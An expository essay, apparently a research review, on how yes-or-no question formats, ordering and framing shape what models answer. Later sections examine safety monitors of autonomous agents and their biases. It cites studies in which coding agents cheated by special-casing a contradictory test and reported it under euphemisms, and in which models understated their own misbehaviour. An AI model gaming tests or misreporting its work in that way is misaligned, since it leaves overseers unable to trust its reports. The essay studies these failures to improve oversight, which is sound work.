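Models do not always use permission to abstain well, either. Kim and Jung's models sometimes picked a wrong option even though the prompt told them to abstain if none was valid. A model that reliably rejects a list with no correct answer in mathematics, where it can check each option, might still guess when the correct answer is listed but the logs are too incomplete to identify it.

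### Do forced choices reveal preferences or create them?

Some questions have no correct answer for the formula to count. For example, the small model might ask whether to rerun the failed batch tonight or wait until morning. If the answering model has to choose, its choice may reflect a preference it already had or one the question created.

Researchers who trust forced choices argue that a model's usual caution hides its leanings. One work that Röttger and colleagues review says that forcing a choice gives a model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". The usual test of this view is whether a model's answers are consistent. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass partly because David Rozado found in 2024 that models lean in the same direction across questionnaires. It concedes that the format misses much of what a model would express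 in free text, and limits its conclusions to positions on this test.

Röttger and colleagues' own results partly support this. They reworded the question in ten ways, for example by asking for a "view" instead of an "opinion", and both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass with every wording. But the models' positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's, and GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

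Agreement between questionnaires is also weaker evidence if they share a format, because they may share its distortions. In 2023 Hartmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a version of the test with the statements negated. The model still leaned left-libertarian but scored much closer to the centre. The lean therefore seems to have been real, but the wording accounted for part of the model's original distance from the centre.

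A stricter consistency test uses choices between pairs. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Passing this test rules out random picking, but it isn't enough to show what the model values, since a model that always chose the longer option would also pass perfectly.

Researchers who think the format creates the preferences test this by loosening the format and checking whether the answers change. Röttger and colleagues argue that the side a model picks only when forced reveals little about the model. That seems too strong, because when interviewers pressed people who had answered "no opinion", those people turned out to have usable views. A changed answer may also partly reflect the new setting, since writing a blog post is a different task from filling in a questionnaire.

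The dispute looks easier to settle for individual questions than for a whole model. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, the models gave the same answer to some statements however they were prompted, while on others they seemed to draw from a range of opinions. A forced choice can reveal a preference when the answer is stable, but otherwise it produces an answer that the next wording may reverse. The questioner can find out which is the case by asking again in another form.

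### Reading a pick, a near-tie and an abstention

A confident pick shows that one option stood out from the others on the small model's list. If "network fault" gets 95% against "database lock" and "bad input", the answering model has probably found evidence for it, or at least against the other two. If the only alternative is "solar flare", the same 95% mostly reflects how unlikely that alternative was. The small model should check the options it offered before relying on the number, and should give a pick more weight if "can't tell from the logs" was among them and the answering model is known to use that option.

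Near-ties can provide different amounts of information. When the logs are missing, the answering model might give the three causes 34%, 33% and 33%, which is close to no information. When the logs contain strong signs of both a lock and a network fault, it might give those causes 49% each and bad input 2%. That practically rules out bad input and leaves the small model two causes to check, perhaps both of them real. A single-letter answer doesn't show which kind of near-tie produced it. If the small model can't get the probabilities, it can repeat the question several times with the options in different orders, and treat a pick that keeps changing as a tie.

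How reliably an abstention indicates ignorance depends on how readily the model abstains. In the third row of the table above, 48 of the 52 abstentions (92%) come from questions the model can't answer. In the last row, the figure is 48 of 68 (71%), so the model could have answered nearly three in ten of the questions it abstained on. An abstention may also mean that the question was unclear, that two causes fit equally well or that the model was trained to avoid the subject. The small model should not count an abstention as a weak "no" in any of these cases. If the answer to "Is it a network fault?" is "don't know", a network fault is as likely as it was before, and the next step is to ask what information is missing.

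## How much can a weaker questioner learn from a series of yes-or-no answers?

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and it usually carries less. Mutual information is the average amount by which an answer reduces the questioner's uncertainty. If the questioner gives a claim probability p, its uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the claim is as likely to be true as false, and 0 when the questioner is certain.

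Suppose the small model thinks there is a 50% chance that the network is at fault, and asks the answering model whether it is. The answering model says "yes" 95% of the time when the network is at fault, but also 35% of the time when it isn't. The small model should then conclude the following:

| Answer | How often it comes | Chance of a network fault afterwards | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
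| Yes | 65% | 73% | 0.84 bits |
| No | 35% | 7% | 0.37 bits |

The average uncertainty left is 0.65 × 0.84 + 0.35 × 0.37, or about 0.68 bits. The small model started with 1 bit, so the answer provides about 0.32 bits. The small model learns more from a "no", because the answering model seldom says "no" when there is a network fault. This assumes that the small model knows how often the answering model wrongly says "yes". If it treats every "yes" as correct, it will be wrong in 27% of those cases.

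Even a perfect answer carries only 0.08 bits on average if the small model is already 99% sure that the network is at fault.

Each answer in a series adds only the information that earlier answers did not provide. Ten perfect answers to well-chosen questions can single out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Ten answers about unrelated claims, worth 0.32 bits each, add up to 3.2 bits, enough to single out one of about nine. If the questions overlap, the total is smaller.

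### Ten questions from Haiku to Opus

Rinberg and colleagues measured how much ten yes-or-no answers help in practice, using models from the Claude 4.5 family. Haiku attempted a problem, asked Opus ten questions about it, and revised its attempt after getting the answers. The method is based on the game Twenty Questions, in which players hear each answer before choosing the next question. In the main runs, though, Haiku wrote all ten questions at once, so it couldn't follow up on a surprising answer.

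Of the eight benchmarks, the five easier ones were GSM8K (school word problems), the algebra, geometry and number theory parts of MATH (competition problems), and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions). The three harder ones were AIME, MBPP (short Python programs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects).

The main measure covers the problems that Haiku first got wrong and Opus got right. After the ten answers, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The 72% figure is based on only 12 problems.

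Haiku would have made some of this gain without Opus, because writing the questions makes it review its work and a second attempt can also succeed by luck. When Haiku simply retried AIME problems it had already solved once, it failed 59% of the time. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions. In another version, Opus wrote both the questions and the answers. Haiku wrote the final solution in every version.

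| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
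| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

On the easier benchmarks, Haiku achieved most of the gain by answering its own questions. Opus's answers added 9 points in geometry and about 4 on GSM8K, but nothing on GPQA or in algebra.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that Opus's knowledge matters more on the harder benchmarks, but the table supports this only weakly when Haiku writes the questions. In that case, Opus's answers raised recovery by about 1.5 points on both MBPP and Humanity's Last Exam and lowered it by 4 on AIME. When Opus also wrote the questions, recovery rose by a further 14 points on MBPP and 5 on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers see this as a sign that question quality is a bottleneck. They found a similar pattern on AIME when they replaced Haiku with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its recovery rate was 5.6% when it answered its own questions, 6.8%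 when Opus answered them, and 13.7% when Opus also wrote them.

The larger gains may also come from the questions themselves, because Haiku reads them and a question can contain a hint. If Opus asks "Should the function compare values only within each tuple?", Haiku learns which mistake to look for before it sees any answer. The ten-bit limit applies only to the answers, so Opus can pass on far more than ten bits when it writes the questions.

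According to the main text, Opus had the correct answer during the main runs, which would make the results too optimistic for real use. But according to an appendix with the same figures, Opus worked from its own solution. The difference may not matter much, because average recovery was 25.8% in these runs and 26.6% in a separate run where Opus definitely had the correct answer. Both averages cover all the problems that at least one of three models (Haiku, Opus and the mid-sized Sonnet) had failed.

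### Ten bits would have been enough

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten bits can identify it. Haiku could have asked whether each of the answer's ten binary digits was a 1. Truthful replies from a model that knew the answer would have given Haiku the right number every time. Instead, it recovered 7% of the problems that Opus could solve. On GPQA, where each question has four options, two yes-or-no questions would have been enough. Haiku recovered 40%, and Rinberg and colleagues note that its questions did not refer to the options.

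They also give an example of a task where they think yes-or-no questions can't help: finding the first five decimal places of √17. A small model can't work these out, so in their view it has nothing useful to ask. But there are only 100,000 possible sets of five digits, and 17 questions that each halve the remaining range would find the right one. A questioner that can't derive an answer can still ask for it efficiently, as long as it has a complete list of the possible answers.

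The small model with the failed payment batch has no such list. It can repeatedly halve the set of causes it knows of, but it won't find the expired certificate if that isn't in the set. Bits are also a poor measure of help when the questioner needs an explanation. The ten binary digits would have given Haiku the AIME answer without showing it where its reasoning went wrong.

### What Haiku asked and what Opus answered

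In the transcripts, Haiku mostly used its ten questions to go through its own solution and ask Opus to confirm each step. In 31% of the problems Haiku recovered, Opus answered "yes" to every question. On a tax problem, for example, Haiku asked whether the solution applied the 10% tax only to nonfood items and whether it included all five prices. Opus confirmed everything, but Haiku still changed its answer, presumably because it had found the error by checking its own work.

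In another 37% of the recoveries, Opus confirmed most of the steps and rejected one or two. In one word problem, someone pressed a button "10 times more" than a friend did. Haiku asked whether this meant adding ten times the friend's presses, and Opus answered no. The format works best in cases like this, where Haiku happened to ask about its own mistake.

When the questioning failed, Haiku often had not asked about its mistake. In the algebra problem it had set up incorrectly, it asked only about the later steps. On programming problems it often asked about side issues, such as whether a function should reject a negative radius or include type hints (notes on what kind of data it expects). Opus could answer such questions correctly without helping Haiku find the bug.

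Haiku's wording probably encouraged the agreement. "Does the solution correctly apply the tax?" names Haiku's own approach and invites a "yes", much like the leading questions that lowered accuracy in Kim and colleagues' tests. The phrase "the solution" may also cause confusion, because in the published algorithm Opus receives the problem and the question, but not Haiku's attempt. Opus may therefore answer "yes" because a correct solution would apply the tax properly, while Haiku takes the answer to be about its own solution.

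Some of the answers were also false. Rinberg and colleagues print five sample transcripts of successful recoveries, and at least two contain a wrong "no". In one, the correct shopping total is $16, made up of $5 of food and $11 of taxed goods. Haiku asked whether $16 was correct, and Opus said no.

The other wrong "no" came on an AIME problem about polynomials of the form x³ + ax² + bx + c, with integer coefficients from −20 to 20. The task is to count the polynomials that have the same value at 2 and at exactly one other integer. Changing c shifts both values equally, so each of the 18 valid pairs of a and b works with all 41 values of c, and the correct answer is 18 × 41 = 738. Haiku asked whether c could take all 41 values and then whether to multiply by 41, and Opus answered no to both.

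Haiku reached the correct result despite these answers, perhaps because it recalculated, although Rinberg and colleagues credit the answers with correcting it. A questioner that obeyed the answers would have abandoned a correct step. A recovery after a "no" therefore does not prove that the "no" was useful.

### Why a hundred questions hardly helped

Rinberg and colleagues also let Haiku ask 100 questions instead of ten. Across all problems that at least one model had failed, recovery rose by 4 points on GSM8K, fell by about 2 in geometry and number theory, and changed by less than a point on the other five benchmarks. The average gain was about 0.1 points.

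The most likely reason is that the questions overlap. Haiku writes the hundredth question with the same understanding of the problem as the first, so if it has misread the problem, most of its questions will rest on the same misreading. If Haiku asks whether each line of a calculation is correct, it learns little after the first few confirmations, even if every answer is true.

More answers also include more false ones. If 5% of Opus's answers are wrong, a set of ten contains at least one false answer about 40% of the time, and a set of 100 contains five on average. Haiku can't identify the false ones, and a single wrong "no" about an essential step may outweigh the benefit of many correct confirmations.

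Choosing each question after hearing the last answer might reduce the overlap, but the evidence is unclear. The researchers tried two batches of five questions, with a judge that scored Haiku's solution after the first batch and could stop the exchange. Average recovery was 22.0%, down from 26.6% with a single batch. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking in stages, because Opus had the correct answer in the single-batch version but worked from its own solution in the two-batch version, and the judge often stopped the exchange after five questions.

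### When earlier questions change later answers

If the answering model can see earlier questions in a series, those questions can also change its answers to later ones. Survey researchers have long known about this effect. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Gallup asked half of the sample about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first.

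| | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore honest | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second. People seem to have judged the second man partly in light of the first.

The effect of question order often depends on how a person answered the earlier question. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, reanalysed an experiment by Schuman and Presser on whether the United States should admit Russian reporters and whether Russia should admit American ones. Among people who refused Russian reporters, 40% said Russia should admit Americans when that question came first, but only 22% did when it came second. Among people who accepted Russian reporters, nearly everyone accepted American ones in either order. The groups who refused were small (40 and 74 people), but it is plausible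 that people who have just turned away one side's reporters feel obliged to be even-handed.

*Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, a chapter by Smith, found in eight of ten examples that the effect of earlier questions depended on how people answered them. The same questions could even move people in opposite directions. In one example, people were first asked whether they agreed with six statements about feeling powerless and left out. Among those who agreed with three, confidence in big companies dropped from 33% to 10% when these questions came first. Among those who agreed with none, it rose from 40% to 52%, although that comparison involves only about 100 people. Opposite movements partly cancel, so an average over everyone understates how much the earlier questions matter.

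In other cases the earlier question itself seems to make the difference, whatever the answer. Fewer people approved of abortion for a woman who wanted no more children if they had first been asked about abortion in cases of birth defects. The drop was about 13 points both among people who approved of abortion for birth defects and among those who did not. Smith suggests that the specific question may change how people understand the general one, because they then realise that the general question is not meant to cover special circumstances. Some order effects persist even when several other questions come in between.

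These effects also vary in strength between populations. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) retested two classic effects on 25,640 people in 12 countries and found that the strength of the even-handedness effect was related to the countries' cultural characteristics.

### Do language models show the same pattern?

Answers in the Clinton and Gore poll shifted a lot with question order, but the share of people who called only one of the two men honest hardly changed. It was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. According to Kang, earlier researchers found about the same balance between question orders in 72 sets of survey data.

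Kang looked for it in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, using 18 pairs of questions. Reversing the question order changed the chance of the model giving two different answers by more than 2 percentage points on 13 of the pairs, with a largest change of 98 points. On 17 of the pairs, the model was nearly certain of most of its answers, so reversing the order tended to either leave an answer unchanged or flip it completely. In a human sample, by contrast, the order may change the answers of a few people in a hundred.

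Kang warns against reading much into the pattern. Swapping the A and B labels changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs with lettered options, so a label effect accounts for some of the results. The pilot also covers only one model, which turned out to be unusual in a later, larger study.

That study, *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), measured how a model's own earlier answer affects its next one. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Pairing each subject's questions in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. For each pair, Armstrong inserted "Yes" as the model's answer to the first question in one conversation and "No" in another, then measured the probability of "yes" to the second question. The two conversations differed only in that single token, so it must have caused any difference in the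 second answer.

All 22 open models in the study, which had 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, shifted their second answers. In 21 of them, the inserted word changed the probability of "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the change was 71 points. Large models also shifted, with a change of 6 points in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 12 points in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

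The direction of the effect is harder to predict than its size. In the three base models, which had no instruction training, an earlier "yes" made another "yes" more likely on most pairs, but in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, it made another "yes" less likely on more than half of the pairs. The direction also depended on the prompt. In the model that Kang had tested, an earlier "yes" raised the chance of another on only 12% of pairs when the model was prompted to act as a survey respondent, but on 81% when it was prompted to act as a helpful assistant.

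Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Someone who has just called chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. Most of the results also come from prompts that told the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult, and one of that person's opinions gives some evidence about the others. These reasons don't apply when a questioner asks about facts, such as what the logs of the payment batch show, because the answering model's earlier "yes" doesn't change the facts.

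Armstrong also traced the effect inside the models, where the difference in activity after "Yes" and after "No" points in a similar direction for many questions. Erasing this shared direction from a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect in every model, while erasing a random direction left at least 75%. Erasing the shared direction also changed some models' answers to questions asked on their own. Even with a gentler version of the edit, three of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept only 60% to 78% of their original answers. The direction therefore seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no", as well as information about its last answer.

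The experiment used short questions, mostly matters of opinion, and inserted answers that the models had not chosen. An answer that a model has worked out itself may affect its next answer differently. But the inserted answers resemble one important case, in which the answering model gets an early question wrong and the error stays in the conversation.

### One conversation or separate ones?

Asking every question in one conversation can make the answers look like more evidence than they are. Suppose the small model asks about two signs of a network fault. For each sign, the answering model says "yes" 95% of the time if the network is at fault and 35% of the time if it isn't. One "yes" raises the probability of a network fault from 50% to 73%. If the two answers are independent given whether the network is at fault, a second "yes" raises it to 88%. But if the second answer merely repeats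 the first, the probability should stay at 73%. After ten such answers, a questioner that treated them as independent would put the probability above 99.99%, when it should still be 73%.

Real carry-over is weaker than outright copying, and Armstrong's results show that it can push the next answer away from the previous one. This makes it hard to correct for afterwards, because the small model would have to know the direction and size of the effect for each pair of questions under its own prompt.

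Asking each question in a separate conversation avoids the problem, because the answering model never sees its earlier answers. The small model can keep the record itself and still choose each question based on the last answer. It has to resend the relevant logs each time, which takes more computation. It should also leave its earlier conclusions out of the new question where it can. For example, the question "Since the database is fine, is the network at fault?" reintroduces the previous answer and presents it as a fact.

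Separate conversations also make contradictions easier to notice. If the answering model indicates in one conversation that the failed connections reached the server, and in another that they never left the building, the small model can infer that at least one answer is wrong. In a single conversation, the answering model might have adjusted its second answer to fit the first.

Asking questions in separate conversations does not make the answers fully independent, because a general tendency to answer "yes" affects all of them. Some questions also cannot be split across conversations. A question about which of two causes is more likely has to present both, and their order may affect the answer.

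## What does framing do to a monitor that relies on yes-or-no verdicts?

So far the small model has mostly asked the questions, but as a monitor it can also answer them. Suppose the company lets the more capable model repair the payment system by itself. Before each action, such as restarting a service or deleting a file, a program shows the small model the action and asks whether it is safe or unsafe. If the small model answers "unsafe", the program raises an alarm and an employee checks the action. The small model can also ask the more capable one what it did, for example whether it changed anything outside the payment system.

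### A rewording can nearly double the alarms

Suppose the more capable model takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. The monitor flags 90% of the unsafe actions and 5% of the safe ones. Then someone changes the question from "Is this action unsafe?" to "Is there anything unsafe about this action?", and the two rates rise to 95% and 10%.

| Wording | Unsafe actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
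|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 585 | 15% |
| Reworded | 95 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 1,085 | 9% |

Most alarms are false even with the original wording, because there are 99 safe actions for every unsafe one. The new wording adds 500 alarms, of which only 5 (1%) are correct. Employees would find as many unsafe actions by checking 500 actions at random.

Catching those five may still be worthwhile if a single missed action could ruin the company. But if the employees have time for only 585 checks and choose at random among the 1,085 alarms, they will find about 51 unsafe actions instead of 90.

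A test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions could easily miss this change, because the monitor would be right 92.5% of the time with either wording.

### Why an alarm threshold doesn't carry over

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates two reasons why a monitor might raise more alarms. It may have become better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, or it may need less evidence before it answers "unsafe". If H is the share of unsafe actions it flags and F the share of safe actions it flags, then its discriminability d′ and its criterion c are

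d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.05) = −1.64. A lower c means the monitor answers "unsafe" more readily. In the example, the new wording lowers c from 0.18 to −0.18 but leaves d′ at 2.93, so the monitor answers "unsafe" more readily without getting better at telling unsafe cases from safe ones.

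We can model this by giving each action a suspicion score that averages 0 for safe actions and 2.93 for unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. With the original wording, the monitor answers "unsafe" whenever the score is above 1.64. The new wording has the same effect as adding 0.36 to every score, so the same threshold now produces the higher rates. To get the old rates back, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 2.01. The operator can't work out the 0.36 from the two questions and has to measure it by testing the new wording on actions already known to be safe or unsafe.

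An action that scored 0 or 4 gets the same verdict under either framing. The 500 actions whose verdict changes all originally scored between 1.28 and 1.64, just below the threshold. Framing affects borderline actions most for the same reason that option order matters most when a model is undecided.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this theory to chat models that refuse harmful requests, counting a refusal as a verdict of "unsafe". It tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The average criterion was 0.55 with a prompt to answer directly and 0.30 with a prompt to refuse harmful requests. At a d′ of 2.35, a criterion of 0.55 means refusing roughly 73% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones, while 0.30 means refusing roughly 81% and 7%.

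Discriminability also changed. For instance, it was 2.46 when prompts told models to answer directly and 2.25 when prompts told them to rely on evidence. But those changes varied from model to model, whereas all 13 models refused more readily when told to refuse. Of the variation that the other factors didn't explain, the type of prompt explained 29% for the criterion and 8% for discriminability. Part of the shift is just models following instructions, since the prompts set different priorities. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three newest models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

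### The same judge with twelve wordings

Better evidence about monitors comes from judge models, which grade the output of other models. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided whether six models had responded harmfully to 400 requests. Zhang wrote the judge's instructions in 12 ways, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions.

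Most of this came from small differences in phrasing. Zhang's instructions varied in whether they told the judge to break a response into separate claims and to play an expert, but even three versions that matched in both respects could differ by 20.1 points. A judge introduced as a "seasoned content safety specialist" was generally stricter than one introduced as a "senior AI safety evaluator", though other words in the instructions also differed. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was right.

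The effect of wording differed widely by subject. For copyright requests, the share of verdicts that found harm varied by 39.6 percentage points between wordings. For cybercrime it varied by only 3.5 points, although the average share was similar (17.5% for copyright and 15.0% for cybercrime). Whether paraphrasing a copyrighted text does harm is debatable, so this looks like another case where wording determines the verdict when the evidence doesn't settle it. The share didn't vary for harassment because the judge found no harm under any wording.

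Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of borderline case when the wording stays fixed. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge's safe-or-unsafe labels with those of people on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 responses that people considered safe, and missed only 3 that they considered unsafe. In all 43 false alarms, the responding model had refused a harmful request and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. The judge apparently reacted to the subject, and a monitor for the payment system might similarly flag every action that contains the word "delete".

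Reversing the question can also change the verdicts. A model that tends to give the affirmative verdict, as some of Huang's models did, would raise too many alarms when asked "Is this unsafe?" and too few when asked "Is this safe?"

### When the monitor can't answer "unclear"

Deleting an old log file may be routine maintenance, or it may destroy evidence. Suppose the monitor reviews 100 actions and finds 5 clearly unsafe, 80 clearly safe and 15 that could be either. If the question's wording leads it to call the doubtful actions safe, it reports 5 unsafe actions. If the wording leads it to call them unsafe, it reports 20. If it could also answer "unclear", it could report 5 unsafe, 15 unclear and 80 safe under both wordings, provided that the wording doesn't change which actions it finds unclear.

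In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared forced choice with a format in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable. They proved that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices alone can't be used to work out how many raters would have marked both "yes" and "no". Adding a "maybe" option for such cases solves the problem. In their simulations, a property such as toxicity also looked rarer under forced choice than when they counted every rater who found the label reasonable.

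Guerdan and colleagues then used real comments that people had rated for toxicity. The available data merged "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so they tried different assumptions about how many of the raters who gave that answer would have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges, agreeing with people on 61% of decisions about which comments to suppress, while Mistral Small agreed on 6%. If 40% would have, Sonnet's agreement fell to 42% and Mistral Small's rose to 100%.

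A judge that called every comment toxic would produce a pattern like Mistral Small's, because its agreement would equal the share of comments that people wanted suppressed. It could look useless or perfect, depending on what people meant by an answer that the data used for more than one meaning. An operator who chooses a monitor by its agreement with human labels could be misled in the same way.

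An "unclear" option creates work for employees. At the rate in the example, they would have to consider 1,500 unclear actions out of every 10,000, more than all the alarms in the table combined.

### Which of these two is more suspicious?

A monitor can compare two actions and pick the more suspicious one instead of labelling each action by itself. Judge models often compare answers this way, and their verdicts can depend on which answer comes first. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) tested an older model, GPT-3.5, in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* by showing it pairs of answers in both orders. It picked whichever answer came first both times in 20% of the pairs, and whichever came second both times in 4%.

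Several newer judges lean toward the second position. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare summaries in both orders. The order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these, Haiku picked the summary shown second both times, and in only one did it pick the summary shown first both times. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in 142 comparisons. It picked the summary shown second both times in 68 of these and the one shown first both times in 38. Of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, only GPT-5.4 had no clear order preference in either of two test conditions. Most of the others favoured the second version, but Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first.

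*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested models that judge edited images and separated the effect of image order from chance. One judge, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images swapped places and 10.5% when the test was repeated with nothing changed.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, used an even simpler check. They had judges compare a response with itself, so the right verdict was always a tie. Qwen3.5-9B called a tie 99.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 95.8%, but Nemotron-3-Nano did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise heavily favoured the first position. The judges then compared all four responses to a prompt in pairs, always in list order. Nemotron chose the first response as the overall winner 67.5% of the time. DeepSeek chose the last 44.6% of the time, even though it had called nearly all the identical pairs ties.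 Without a position effect, both figures should have been about 25%.

A judge can pass a test with identical responses and still lean to one side when the responses differ slightly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that repeated verdicts changed most often on pairs that were nearly tied. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored answers separately and then compared them. The separate scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average, but the judges still picked winners. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

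A program that monitors payments might compare each new action with a known safe one and always show the new action second. If its judge favored the second position as strongly as Haiku did, many harmless actions would look suspicious. Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders would reveal this bias.

### When is a ranking enough?

A monitor with biased verdicts can still be useful if it ranks unsafe actions above safe ones. In the example, adding 0.36 to every score leaves the order unchanged, so employees who check the 585 highest-scoring actions find the same 90 unsafe ones with either wording. But this result depends on conditions that a yes-or-no monitor often fails to meet.

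The operator needs scores to rank the actions, but an "unsafe" verdict alone leaves 1,085 of them tied. Gondara and colleagues measured how often such ties occur. They had three judges rate 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, usually four responses per prompt, in several formats. They then broke ties at random and checked how often a judge's top choice was the response GPT-4 had rated highest.

| Format | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice agreed with GPT-4's |
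|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

Picking at random would have agreed 36% of the time. The 0–100 scale did best, but the judges used only 33 to 37 of its 101 values, mostly multiples of five. It separated responses about as well as a scale with 7 to 10 equally used levels.

These ratings were used to choose training data, and models trained on the different selections did not detectably differ in quality. That result is less reassuring for a monitor, because one unsafe action can do much more harm than a few badly chosen training examples among thousands. The ties depend on the judge giving only its most probable answer. If the program can read the probability the judge assigns to "unsafe", even a yes-or-no question provides a finely graded score.

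The framing must also shift all the scores by about the same amount. Zhang's results suggest that it often doesn't, since rewording changed verdicts on copyright far more than on cybercrime. If a new wording adds 1 to the score of every file deletion and nothing to the score of a network change, harmless deletions can score higher than dangerous network changes. Zhang found that the six models stayed in mostly the same order across wordings, with an average correlation of 0.89 between rankings. But GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with some wordings and less safe with others. Each model's rank also summarises up to 400 verdicts, which averages out much of the noise in single verdicts, whereas a monitor has to rank single actions.

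Finally, a ranking is useful only if the actions can wait, because a program that must allow or block a deletion immediately needs a threshold. A ranking also doesn't show how many actions are unsafe. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were unsafe one day, employees who checked the top 585 would miss at least 1,415 of them. They could also conclude that the monitor had been unusually accurate, when in fact far more actions than usual were unsafe.

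### Asking a model what it did

The small model could also ask the more capable one directly, "Did you change anything outside the payment system?" Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried a similar question in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using two Qwen models trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. After a model answered a question on one of these subjects, the researchers asked it whether it had made any inaccurate or biased statements. In another version, they presented the same answer as a different model's and asked the model to assess it.

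The models judged their own answers well when the answers appeared to be someone else's, nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. When asked about "your last response", Qwen3-32B still detected falsehoods but wrongly labelled more of its truthful answers as untruthful. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking applied that label more often to truthful answers than to untruthful ones, so the label was, if anything, evidence that an answer was truthful. The two framings differed in more than the supposed author, so the comparison doesn't prove that the word "you" caused the difference.

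Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, varied the form of the question more systematically, but asked models what they would do instead of what they had done. They measured how often models misbehaved in various situations, for instance by lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and compared these rates with the models' predictions. For direct questions, the average correlation was 0.04, so the answers barely indicate which situations are riskier and fail even the ranking test.

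Less personal questions worked somewhat better. The correlation was 0.16 when the question was about capable AI agents in general, and 0.22 when the model had to say which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour. Asking a model about itself lowered its estimates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points compared with asking about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also tried the list experiment from survey research, in which respondents state only how many items on a list apply to them, which hides any single admission. This method revealed nothing where direct questions had failed. Larger, newer models did not report on themselves detectably better.

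A model that has just finished a task may do better because it still has the record of its actions, but that doesn't guarantee a plain report. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents wrote code for which one test contradicted the specification, and some cheated by adding a special case to pass it. In 97% of the 467 cheating episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. The agents weren't asked about cheating, and what they told the user varied widely between models. Many mentioned the special case under a neutral name such as "compatibility value" but did not admit that it broke the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and reported the contradictory test in 238.

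A yes-or-no question would rule out the euphemism. But an agent that thinks of its special case as a compatibility value might sincerely answer no to "Did you break the specification?" The question "Does the code treat this input differently from all others?" leaves less to interpretation, and the small model can check the answer.

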